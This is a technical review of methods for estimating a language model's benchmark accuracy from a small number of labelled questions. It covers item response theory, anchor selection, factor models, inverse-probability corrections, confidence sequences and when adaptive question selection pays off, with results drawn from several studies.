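Item response theory comes from standardised tests such as the SAT. It gives each test-taker, here a language model, an ability $u$, and each question $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. The chance of a right answer is

$$p_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(u-b_j)}} .$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when the discrimination is 1 and 95% when it is 3. The evaluator estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations from the table of past results. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that questions with high discrimination are more informative about a model's ability, especially when their difficulty is close to that ability.

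A single ability can't describe a model that is good at programming and bad at law. A factor model therefore gives each model a list of numbers $u$ and each question a matching list $v_j$. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u\cdot v_j}} .$$

The entries may come to represent skills such as coding or reasoning, but nobody has to name the skills in advance.

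### A hundred questions instead of 14,000

*Anchor Points* (2023) found that very different language models make highly correlated predictions on many pairs of questions, so benchmarks contain a lot of redundancy. Its method selects a small set of questions, called anchors, to represent the rest.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, combined anchors with item response theory. They grouped questions with similar fitted values and kept one question from each group. The new model answers only these anchors, and each result counts in proportion to the size of its group. The anchor results also give an estimate of the model's ability, and from this the formula predicts a chance $\hat p_j$ for every other question. With $S$ as the set of labelled questions, this gives another estimate of accuracy:

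$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\left(\sum_{i\in S} z_i+\sum_{j\notin S}\hat p_j\right).$$

The final score is a weighted average of the two estimates. The weight depends on how far off the predictions were for earlier models whose results the researchers held back.

A test of this method used 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Three quarters of the models supplied the earlier records, and the rest were treated as new. With 100 of the 14,000 questions in MMLU, the average error was about 2 percentage points. When the new models were chosen at random, the error stayed within 4 points for nearly all of them. For a model with 60% accuracy, 100 randomly chosen questions would give an average error of about 3.9 points, and reducing that to 2 points would take about 380 questions.

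Maia Polo and colleagues concluded that 100 chosen questions per benchmark are enough. The average error was also about 2 points when the most recent quarter of the models served as the new ones. But they warned that a rapid increase in capabilities could cause larger errors, and recommended updating the questions and the fitted values regularly.

### Models better than the recorded ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested that situation directly. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results from at least 84 models on each. In one test, a random 75% of the models served as records and the other 25% as new models. In the other, the records came from the weakest half of the models, and the new models were the strongest 30%. The researchers repeated each test 100 times. These are average errors in percentage points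 for six of the methods:

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 11.1 |
| Weighted anchors | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
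| Anchors with item response theory | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The regression learns from the earlier models how results on the sampled questions relate to the full score. It works very well for models similar to the earlier ones, even with randomly chosen questions, so careful selection adds little. For stronger models, its error is about three times that of the plain average, and using four times as many questions hardly reduces it. The method in *tinyBenchmarks* loses much less accuracy on stronger models, but it no longer beats a random sample.

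In Zhang and colleagues' results, the best regression method has an average error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, while random sampling has 3.3 points with 100. These averages don't support their claim that random sampling with twice the data beats every other method, even for similar models.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) finds the same weakness in a newer method. The method chooses questions that are closely related to the full score but not to one another, then uses a more flexible regression. With records from 30 earlier models and a tenth of the questions, its root-mean-square error was 1.9 points for new models similar to the earlier ones, compared with 3.5 for a random sample. When the earlier models came from the weaker half and the new ones from the top 30%, the method's error was 11.4 points, compared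 with 3.8 for a random sample. It then put about 24% of pairs of models in the wrong order, twice as many as random sampling did.

The same study also left whole model families out of the records, and the error stayed at 1.9 points. The estimates therefore suffer less when the records lack a model's developer than when they lack models of similar ability. Bowyer and colleagues point out that their regression pulls extreme scores towards the middle, so it underestimates the best models. The most recent models in *tinyBenchmarks* caused little trouble, probably because a newer model on a public leaderboard is often no better than the best older ones.

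### Why uncorrected predictions have no error bound

The prediction formula above uses the actual results for the labelled questions, so its whole error comes from the others:

$$\hat\theta-\theta = \left(1-\frac nN\right)\times\text{average of }(\hat p_j-z_j)\text{ over the unlabelled questions}.$$

Suppose a new model gets 80 of 100 anchors right on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Without further assumptions, these labels prove only that its accuracy on the whole set is between 0.6% and 99.9%. Any narrower range depends on the new model's results following the same pattern as those of earlier models. If the model is right on 80% of the remaining questions and the formula predicts 70%, the estimate is almost 10 points too low, and this error may not be visible in the anchor results.

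If the evaluator chooses which questions to label at random, those questions are a fair sample of the pool and can be used to measure this error. The evaluator can then correct the average prediction by adding the average of result minus prediction on those questions, as with an automatic judge.

The last method in the table, which Zhang and colleagues call AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting), fits a separate regression for each new model to predict its result on a question from the earlier models' results on that question. It uses the same labels to train the regression and to correct its predictions, so the estimate isn't exactly unbiased, but it approaches the true accuracy as labels are added.

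With 50 labels, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, even for stronger models. But its error was only 12.6% lower on average, a reduction an evaluator could also get from about 30% more random labels. The correction protects against bad predictions but can't make them useful, so AIPW also did worse on models that differed more from the recorded ones. *BayesAME* (2026) presents a Bayesian extension that matches or outperforms the original.

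### Factorized Active Querying

Wu, Nair and Candès's method, Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), combines a factor model with unequal selection and a correction. It first fits the factor model to the earlier models' results, which may be incomplete, and then keeps the question factors $v_j$ fixed. The new model's factors start at the average of the earlier models' factors, with an uncertainty based on how much those factors varied.

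Every label updates the new model's factors, which changes the predictions for all the questions. In a simplified case with one factor, the model's factor starts at 0 with a variance of 1, and its predicted chance of answering any question correctly is 50%. The model then correctly answers a question whose factor is 2. The update moves the model's factor to 0.5 and halves its variance. The predicted chance rises to 73% for other questions with a factor of 2, and to 62% for those with a factor of 1.

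The method combines two scores to pick the next question. The uncertainty score is $\sqrt{\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}$, which gives the lowest variance when the predictions are right. The learning score estimates how much a label would improve the model's factors, counting only improvements that matter for its overall accuracy. The learning score has most of the weight at first, and its share falls steadily, reaching zero after a set fraction of the budget. If that fraction is a quarter and the budget is 1,200 labels, the two scores have equal weight after 150 labels, and only the uncertainty score remains after 300.

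Early predictions are unreliable, so the method can also start with nearly equal selection chances and gradually give the scores more weight. It then mixes in a share $\tau$ of uniform selection, the usual safeguard against very small selection chances. With $\tau = 0.05$, every question has at least a twentieth of the chance it would have under uniform selection.

The correction uses inverse-probability weighting. If the method picks question $i_t$ at step $t$, and the chance of picking it was $q_t(i_t)$, the label gives one estimate of the pool accuracy:

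$$x_t = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\hat p_j+\frac{z_{i_t}-\hat p_{i_t}}{N\,q_t(i_t)} .$$

Suppose the predictions average 60%, and the method picks a question with a 70% predicted chance of a right answer twice as often as uniform sampling would. A right answer then gives $x_t = 0.60+0.30/2 = 75\%$, and a wrong one gives $x_t = 0.60-0.70/2 = 25\%$. The method makes every prediction in $x_t$ before the question is labelled, so each $x_t$ is unbiased even if the factor model is badly wrong.

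After $n$ labels, the estimate is the average of the $x_t$, and the 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n} ,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the average variance of the $x_t$ from the weighted differences between results and predictions. Good predictions make these differences small, which narrows the interval.

The same question can be drawn more than once. When Wu and colleagues excluded questions that already had labels but left the formulas unchanged, coverage fell well below 95% at moderate and large budgets, because the weights no longer matched the actual selection probabilities. The estimates hardly became more precise. An evaluator can presumably reuse the stored label for a repeated question, so repeats needn't require new labels.

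### The test on 2,200 newer models

The researchers collected the results of about 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and sorted the models by release date. The older half supplied the records, and the newer half were the test models. One pool of questions was MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, and the other combined five benchmarks, with 9,574 questions in all. The researchers evaluated each test model 100 times at each of ten budgets, from 2.5% to 25% of the pool.

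With complete records, the effective sample size was 4 to 5 times that of uniform sampling. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 1,500 labels gave intervals as narrow as about 7,500 uniformly sampled ones. The effective sample size was also 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best simpler method, which the researchers selected after seeing the test results. Average coverage was close to 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. It didn't vary systematically with a model's release date or accuracy.

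The comparison with uniform sampling may overstate the gain. In the published formula for the uniform baseline, each question has the same independent chance of being labelled, and the estimate divides the number of right answers by the planned number of labels, not the actual number. Its variance is about $\theta/n$, compared with $\theta(1-\theta)/n$ for the plain average of a random sample. If the experiments used this formula, a gain of 4 to 5 for a model with 40% accuracy would be only 2.4 to 3 over the plain average.

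Further tests on the combined pool changed the records or grouped the test models. These gains use the same uniform baseline:

| Test | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|
| No Qwen2.5 or QwQ models in the records, tested on 321 models from that family | 2.5 to 3.6 |
| Only the older half of the recorded models | 3.3 to 3.6 |
| 5% of past results reversed at random | 3.9 to 4.4 |
| Quarter of test models with the worst initial predictions | 2.6 |
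| Quarter of test models with the best initial predictions | 5.4 |

Coverage stayed within 0.6 percentage points of 95% throughout. Bad predictions therefore reduce the savings but have little effect on the interval's reliability, whereas with an uncorrected regression they would directly distort the score. However, none of these tests used records from only weak models to evaluate only strong ones, as Zhang and colleagues did, so the gain could be smaller for a model much stronger than those in the records.

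The savings are small for a new benchmark. To test this case, the researchers treated GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as if it had no past results. They gave each question the average factors of the eight MMLU-Pro questions with the most similar text. The effective sample size was at most 1.32 times that of uniform sampling, so 100 labels gave at most the precision of 132 uniformly sampled ones.

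Wu and colleagues compared FAQ with a method that uses the same factor model but goes through the questions in a fixed order and decides whether to label each one. FAQ gave narrower intervals at budgets below about 10% of the pool, but the other method did better at larger ones, partly because FAQ uses some of a large budget on repeated questions.

### An asymptotic guarantee at a fixed budget

The estimate is unbiased at any number of labels, but the proof of 95% coverage holds only as the budget and the pool grow without limit. The proof relies on a central limit theorem for results that depend on earlier choices, and it requires the variance of the $x_t$ to stabilize. The interval is valid only for accuracy on the pool, and only at a budget fixed in advance.

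An evaluator could replace the normal approximation with a simple finite-sample bound, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's bound to draws that depend on earlier results. With $\tau = 0.05$, a weight can be as large as 20, so the correction in $x_t$ can lie anywhere between −20 and 20. That range is 40 times as wide as the range of a plain label, and so is the interval. At 1,200 labels, the half-width is

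$$40\times\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2\times1200}} \approx 1.57 ,$$

or 157 percentage points, when the whole scale from 0% to 100% is only 100 points long. Reaching ±5 points would take about 1.2 million labels. The inequality has to allow for the largest possible weight at every step, even though such weights are rare in practice, so the result says little about the method's real error. But it means that an evaluator who needs a finite-sample guarantee can't get a useful one from FAQ this way.

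### The cost of records and tuning

Complete records of 2,200 models on MMLU-Pro contain about 26.5 million results. An evaluator who had to produce them, and then saved 6,000 labels on each new model, would break even after about 4,400 new models if every result cost the same. The method therefore makes sense mainly when the records already exist, as on a public leaderboard or in a company that tests many versions of its own models. Even with only 12% to 42% of the past results, FAQ clearly beat the simpler methods, and with 0.1% it kept a small advantage at all but the two largest budgets.

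The method also has four settings to tune, including the share of uniform selection and the speed of the shift between scores. Wu and colleagues tried 400 combinations on the most recent fifth of the recorded models, running each combination five times. If the records have gaps, every run may require new labels, which the reported budgets don't include. Tuning could then require labels for nearly all the questions for each of the 440 validation models. Wu and colleagues recommend default values for two of the settings, which reduces the number of labels needed, and an organisation that evaluates many similar models can use the same tuned settings for all of them. In the GPQA test, the factor model needed no past GPQA results, but tuning still used 443 validation models.

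One run over all 2,200 test models takes less than a minute of computation on a single H100 processor. Waiting for labels may be a bigger problem, because the choice of each question depends on the previous result. That is easy with automatic grading, but human graders would have to return one verdict at a time. Wu and colleagues leave picking questions in batches and allowing partial credit to future work.

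## Choosing items, using predictions and checking continuously in one procedure

Weights correct for unequal selection, labelled items correct the errors in surrogate scores, and confidence sequences let the evaluator stop at any time. An evaluator who wants all three can't apply one correction after another, because a confidence sequence requires every bet to be fair given all the labels so far. The LURE estimate doesn't meet this condition, since it is right only on average over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn. If the first 100 labels happen to include too many right answers, the estimate after 101 labels will probably also be too high, and a gambler who knew this could profit. The evaluator therefore needs to bet on a new quantity at each label, one whose expected value given all earlier labels is the pool accuracy.

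### A signal with the right mean after every label

*CELEUS*, which Zhijian Zhou and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, constructs such a quantity for draws without replacement. Let $J_t$ be the set of items still unlabelled before draw $t$, $p_j$ the predicted chance that the model is right on item $j$, and $q_t(j)$ the chance of picking that item next. The paper works with error rates. Written for accuracy, its signal is

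$$x_t = \frac1N\Big(\sum_{s<t}z_{i_s}+\sum_{j\in J_t}p_j\Big)+\frac{z_{i_t}-p_{i_t}}{N\,q_t(i_t)} .$$

The part in brackets uses the known results where they exist and predictions everywhere else. The last term corrects the predictions with the new label. Because this term is weighted by inverse probability, the selection chances cancel in its mean, which is $\frac1N\sum_{j\in J_t}(z_j-p_j)$ whatever the earlier labels were. Adding this mean to the bracketed part cancels the predictions and leaves the true results for all $N$ items, so the mean of $x_t$ is the pool accuracy.

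Suppose a pool has ten items, three of them labelled, and two of those three answers are right. The prediction for each of the other seven is 0.8, and the evaluator picks among them uniformly. The first part is then (2 + 5.6)/10 = 76%. A right answer raises the signal to 90%, and a wrong one lowers it to 20%. If five of the seven remaining answers are right, the signal averages (5 × 90 + 2 × 20)/7 = 70%, which is the true share of right answers in the pool.

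This works only if the evaluator fixes the predictions before labelling starts and bases each item's chance of selection only on labels already seen.

In the main experiments, the predictions come from the tested model. The predicted chance that its answer is right is the sum of the squared probabilities it gives to the possible answers. If it gives 90% to one answer and 10% to another, the prediction is 0.82. A smaller model is also used to choose items. In this example, the item's score is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 if the smaller model agrees with the tested model's answer and 0.82 if it disagrees, so disputed items are over four times as likely to be chosen. The method then mixes in 40% uniform selection, which keeps every weight below 2.5.

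The method then uses the signals in the two-sided betting game described earlier. It eliminates a candidate when the capital reaches $40 instead of $20, because it reserves half of the 5% error probability for the step from the pool to the population.

### The price of moving from the pool to the population

The fixed allowance that *CELEUS* adds at each end of the interval for this step comes from Hoeffding's bound, applied to the whole pool as a random sample from the population. With an error probability of $\alpha_2$, it is

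$$\Delta_N = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha_2)}{2N}} .$$

At $\alpha_2 = 0.025$, this is 4.7 points for a pool of 1,000 items and 0.47 points for a pool of 100,000. With 1,000 items, the interval is therefore at least 9.4 points wide even when every item is labelled. An interval 5 points wide requires a pool of more than 3,500 items.

An evaluator who picks items uniformly doesn't need this allowance. If the pool is a random sample from the population, so is a uniform random sample from the pool, and its labels give a betting interval for population accuracy. For a model with 90% accuracy and 1,000 labels, the closed-form betting interval described earlier has a half-width of 3.5 points, which is less than the allowance alone. An evaluator needs the allowance to estimate population accuracy while using predictions for the unlabelled items and picking some items more often than others. An evaluator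 who only wants pool accuracy can drop it and use the whole 5% for the betting game.

### Labels needed for an interval 5 points wide

The experiments used three classification benchmarks: SST-2, MMLU and AG News, which asks for the topic of a news article. There were six pairings of a smaller model with a tested one, such as Llama-3-8B with Llama-3-70B, and 50 runs for each. Labelling stopped when the interval for population accuracy was 5 points wide, or ±2.5 points. These are the median numbers of labels:

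| Method | SST-2 (pool of 68,221) | MMLU (115,700) | AG News (127,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain betting interval, uniform selection | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| The new signal without predictions, uniform selection | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| Full method | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |
| Full method, selection based on the true prediction errors | 2,698 | 1,923 | 4,238 |

The MMLU pool apparently includes the benchmark's training questions. With only the 14,042 test questions, the allowance would be 1.25 points, which is half the target half-width. Reaching the same precision would then require far more labels.

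The full method needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than the plain betting interval. Much of this saving doesn't come from predictions or item selection, since the version in the second row uses neither and still needs 37% to 46% fewer labels. That version had labelled only 4% to 7% of the pool when it stopped, so accounting for items already drawn can't explain the difference. A likelier cause is that its early bets are smaller. The new signal can fall outside 0% to 100%, so the method scales it to a wider range, which limits the early bets. Large early bets waste capital when the interval doesn't have to be narrow until thousands of items have been labelled. Compared with the second row, the full method needs 18% fewer labels on SST-2, 37% fewer on MMLU and 30% fewer on AG News.

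A normal interval of the same width, computed once, needs about 1,540 labels at 50% accuracy and fewer at any other accuracy. The full method's median label counts are two to four times as high. Checking after every label roughly triples the number of labels a good betting interval needs. The allowance takes up 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of the available 2.5, which raises the number by a further 44% to 67%. Using predictions and choosing items offset only part of these increases.

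The plain betting interval in the table is also a weak baseline. The closed-form betting interval, with uniform selection and no predictions, would reach ±2.5 points after about 5,700 labels in its worst case, 50% accuracy. The full method needed slightly more on AG News, 5,840. For Mixtral-8×7B, which was wrong on 10.4% of SST-2, the full method needed 2,422 labels with Llama-3-8B as the smaller model. The closed-form interval would need about 2,100, and a fixed-size normal interval about 570.

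At most 1.3% of the full method's intervals missed the accuracy on the full benchmark, while the method permits 5% to miss, so the intervals are wider than necessary. Better-sized bets would probably narrow them. The exact guarantee assumes that the evaluator tests every possible accuracy, but the experiments used a grid of 2,000 values.

### Good predictions save more than good selection

A further experiment varied the two ingredients separately. It measured the quality of the predictions by how much they reduced the squared error of a baseline predictor, from 0 for no reduction to 0.8 for a reduction of 80%. Selection was either uniform or based on the true prediction errors, which no evaluator could know. These are the median numbers of labels for the same 5-point width:

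| Benchmark and selection | Prediction quality 0 | Prediction quality 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, uniform | 16,854 | 2,718 |
| SST-2, based on true errors | 8,060 | 1,830 |
| MMLU, uniform | 7,348 | 1,678 |
| MMLU, based on true errors | 2,434 | 1,339 |

Under uniform selection, better predictions cut the number of labels by 84% on SST-2 and 77% on MMLU. With good predictions, even selecting items by their true errors saved only another 33% and 20%. The guarantee still holds with bad predictions, but the procedure can need many more labels. The 16,854 labels on SST-2 are more than four times the median for the version without predictions in the main experiment.

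Realistic selection achieves less. With the predictions held fixed, the method's own selection rule reduced the signal's variance by 27% on SST-2, 20% on MMLU and 5% on AG News, compared with uniform selection.

The method also works for scores between 0 and 1. In a test with 99,442 prompts, an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of Qwen2.5-72B's replies, and the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model's replies served as predictions. The full method needed a median of 529 evaluations, compared with 765 without predictions and about 746 for the plain betting interval. The best of five settings used 80% uniform selection, so most of the saving probably came from the predictions. Because the setting was chosen on the same prompts, the result looks somewhat better than it would on new ones.

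In the main experiments, the full method has to run the tested model on the whole pool, so these savings in labels must cover the cost of the extra model calls. Compared with the version without predictions, it saved 688 labels on SST-2 but needed outputs for another 64,377 items, or about 94 extra model calls per label saved. The figure is about 59 on MMLU and 49 on AG News. If the outputs already exist, the remaining computation takes at most about half a second per label, so its cost is negligible next to the price of a human label.

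### Confidence sequences from earlier models' records

Hsu and Shekhar predict each result from earlier models' records, so they don't need outputs. They use the same factor model as Factorized Active Querying but replace its intervals, which are valid only for a budget fixed in advance, with confidence sequences. They build these sequences in two ways.

One is a betting game with a signal much like the one above, except that the same question can come up again and every label updates the predictions. The other compares likelihoods. For each candidate accuracy, it adjusts the predicted chances of a right answer until they average to the candidate, keeping the changes as small as possible and counting changes to frequently selected questions more heavily. If a question's predicted chance is 90% and the adjusted chance is 80%, a right answer multiplies the capital against the candidate by 0.9/0.8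 = 1.125, and a wrong one by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. When the predicted chances are correct, no other valid bet makes the capital grow faster on average for a given selection rule.

Their adaptive selection rule sets each item's chance of being selected so that the capital against whichever end of the current interval is harder to eliminate grows as fast as possible. In their analysis, two things can slow this growth.

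The first is prediction mismatch, the gap between predicted and actual chances. It affects the likelihood method most, because wrong predictions slow the growth of the capital against a false candidate and can make it shrink. In the betting game, the signal keeps the right mean, so wrong predictions only add variance. When Hsu and Shekhar added random errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.3 to the true chances, the likelihood intervals widened more than the betting ones.

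Very uneven selection chances are the other cause, and they mainly hurt the betting game. A question with a small chance of selection gets a large weight, so the player has to bet cautiously to avoid losing everything on one surprise. Let $c$ be the smallest selection chance as a share of the uniform chance. The largest safe bet on high values against a candidate $m$ is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{1}{m+1/c} .$$

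For $m = 0.5$, the limit on the bet is 0.67 under uniform selection and 0.049 at $c = 0.05$, the floor in their adaptive rule. The best bet is roughly the distance from the candidate to the true accuracy, divided by the signal's variance. For a candidate 5 points away and a variance of 0.25, the best bet is 0.2, which is within the limit for uniform selection but above the limit at the 0.05 floor. The 40% floor in *CELEUS* gives a limit of 0.33, which would rarely restrict the bet at this precision.

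Hsu and Shekhar acknowledge that their bounds on the interval widths are too loose to show which method is better, so the comparison relies on simulations with 500 questions and target widths of 5 to 15 points. In one set, the methods were given the true chance of a right answer to every question. The likelihood method usually needed fewer labels than betting, and betting did much worse with adaptive selection than with uniform selection. Since the predictions were exact, the likely cause is that adaptive selection gives questions unequal chances of being chosen.

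The other set used predictions from the factor model, which was fitted to earlier models' MMLU-Pro records with an average accuracy of 26.0%. The researchers simulated five new models with average accuracies of 16.2%, 25.4%, 41.9%, 83.0% and 94.4%, and compared uniform selection, the adaptive rule and two mixtures of strategies. No selection rule was best for every model. The intervals narrowed more slowly for the three models least like the earlier ones, and betting with uniform selection was competitive for all five.

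This evidence is preliminary because each setting had only 16 runs, so a single miss lowers the measured coverage to 94%. The experiments also tested a grid of 400 candidate accuracies, and the researchers warn that this shortcut doesn't guarantee the stated coverage. Because questions can repeat, about 37% of the pool would still be unlabelled after 500 uniform draws. With a pool this small, an evaluator would do better to draw without replacement.

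### Similar findings for a stream of items

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reached a similar view of a related problem, in which items arrive in a fixed order and the evaluator decides for each one whether to collect its label or rely on a prediction. An earlier method sets the probability of collecting a label halfway between a constant and a value based on the prediction's uncertainty. When Sfyraki and Wang reran that method's code on a post-election survey, a constant probability gave slightly narrower intervals than this mixture.

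They then compared three policies on politeness ratings, wine reviews, the survey and a synthetic dataset, with 50 trials each. A policy that quickly settles on a constant chance of labelling each item gave intervals about as narrow as the uncertainty-based policy did, and slightly narrower on two datasets. Both did better than the third policy, which used a constant chance and a prediction model that never learned from the labels. Here too, the improvement seems to come from better predictions rather than from choosing which items to label.

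Their theory supports a narrower claim. They show that if the chance of labelling the current item can't depend on that item, it should be as high as the budget allows. This is unsurprising, because a higher chance always lowers the variance, and it leaves open whether letting the chance depend on the item would help. They also prove an error bound that holds throughout the stream, but it is of little use for stopping early. The running estimate divides by the planned number of items rather than the number seen so far, so for a true mean of 80%, the bound is still at least 40 points halfway through.

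### When adaptive selection pays

An evaluator can estimate the possible gain before buying any labels. If the predicted chances $p_j$ are correct, the best selection rule multiplies the variance under uniform selection, with the same predictions, by

$$\frac{\Big(\frac1N\sum_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}\Big)^2}{\frac1N\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)} .$$

This ratio is 1 when all the items are equally uncertain, and it falls as their uncertainty becomes more uneven. For one of the simulated models in Hsu and Shekhar, the chance of a right answer is 90% on 80% of the questions, 70% on 15% and 10% on the remaining 5%. The ratio is 0.97, so even knowing these chances exactly would reduce the variance by only 3%. Uniform selection did well for that model, as such a small gain would suggest.

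The gain is larger when most items are nearly certain and a few are very uncertain. If the predicted chance of a correct answer is 99% for 80% of the items and 50% for the others, the best selection reduces the variance by 44%. Mixing in 40% uniform selection still reduces it by 40%, so a high minimum selection probability gives up little of the gain and protects against overconfident predictions.

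Adaptive selection is therefore worth trying when the predictions separate easy items from doubtful ones, records of similar models show that they do so reliably, and labels are expensive enough to justify any extra model calls. For population accuracy, the pool must also be large enough that the allowance takes up only a small part of the target half-width. Uniform selection is safer if the ratio is above about 0.9 or the new model may be much stronger than the models the predictions are based on. The evaluator can still use the predictions to narrow the interval for pool accuracy, and can request labels in batches because the choice of items no longer depends on earlier results.
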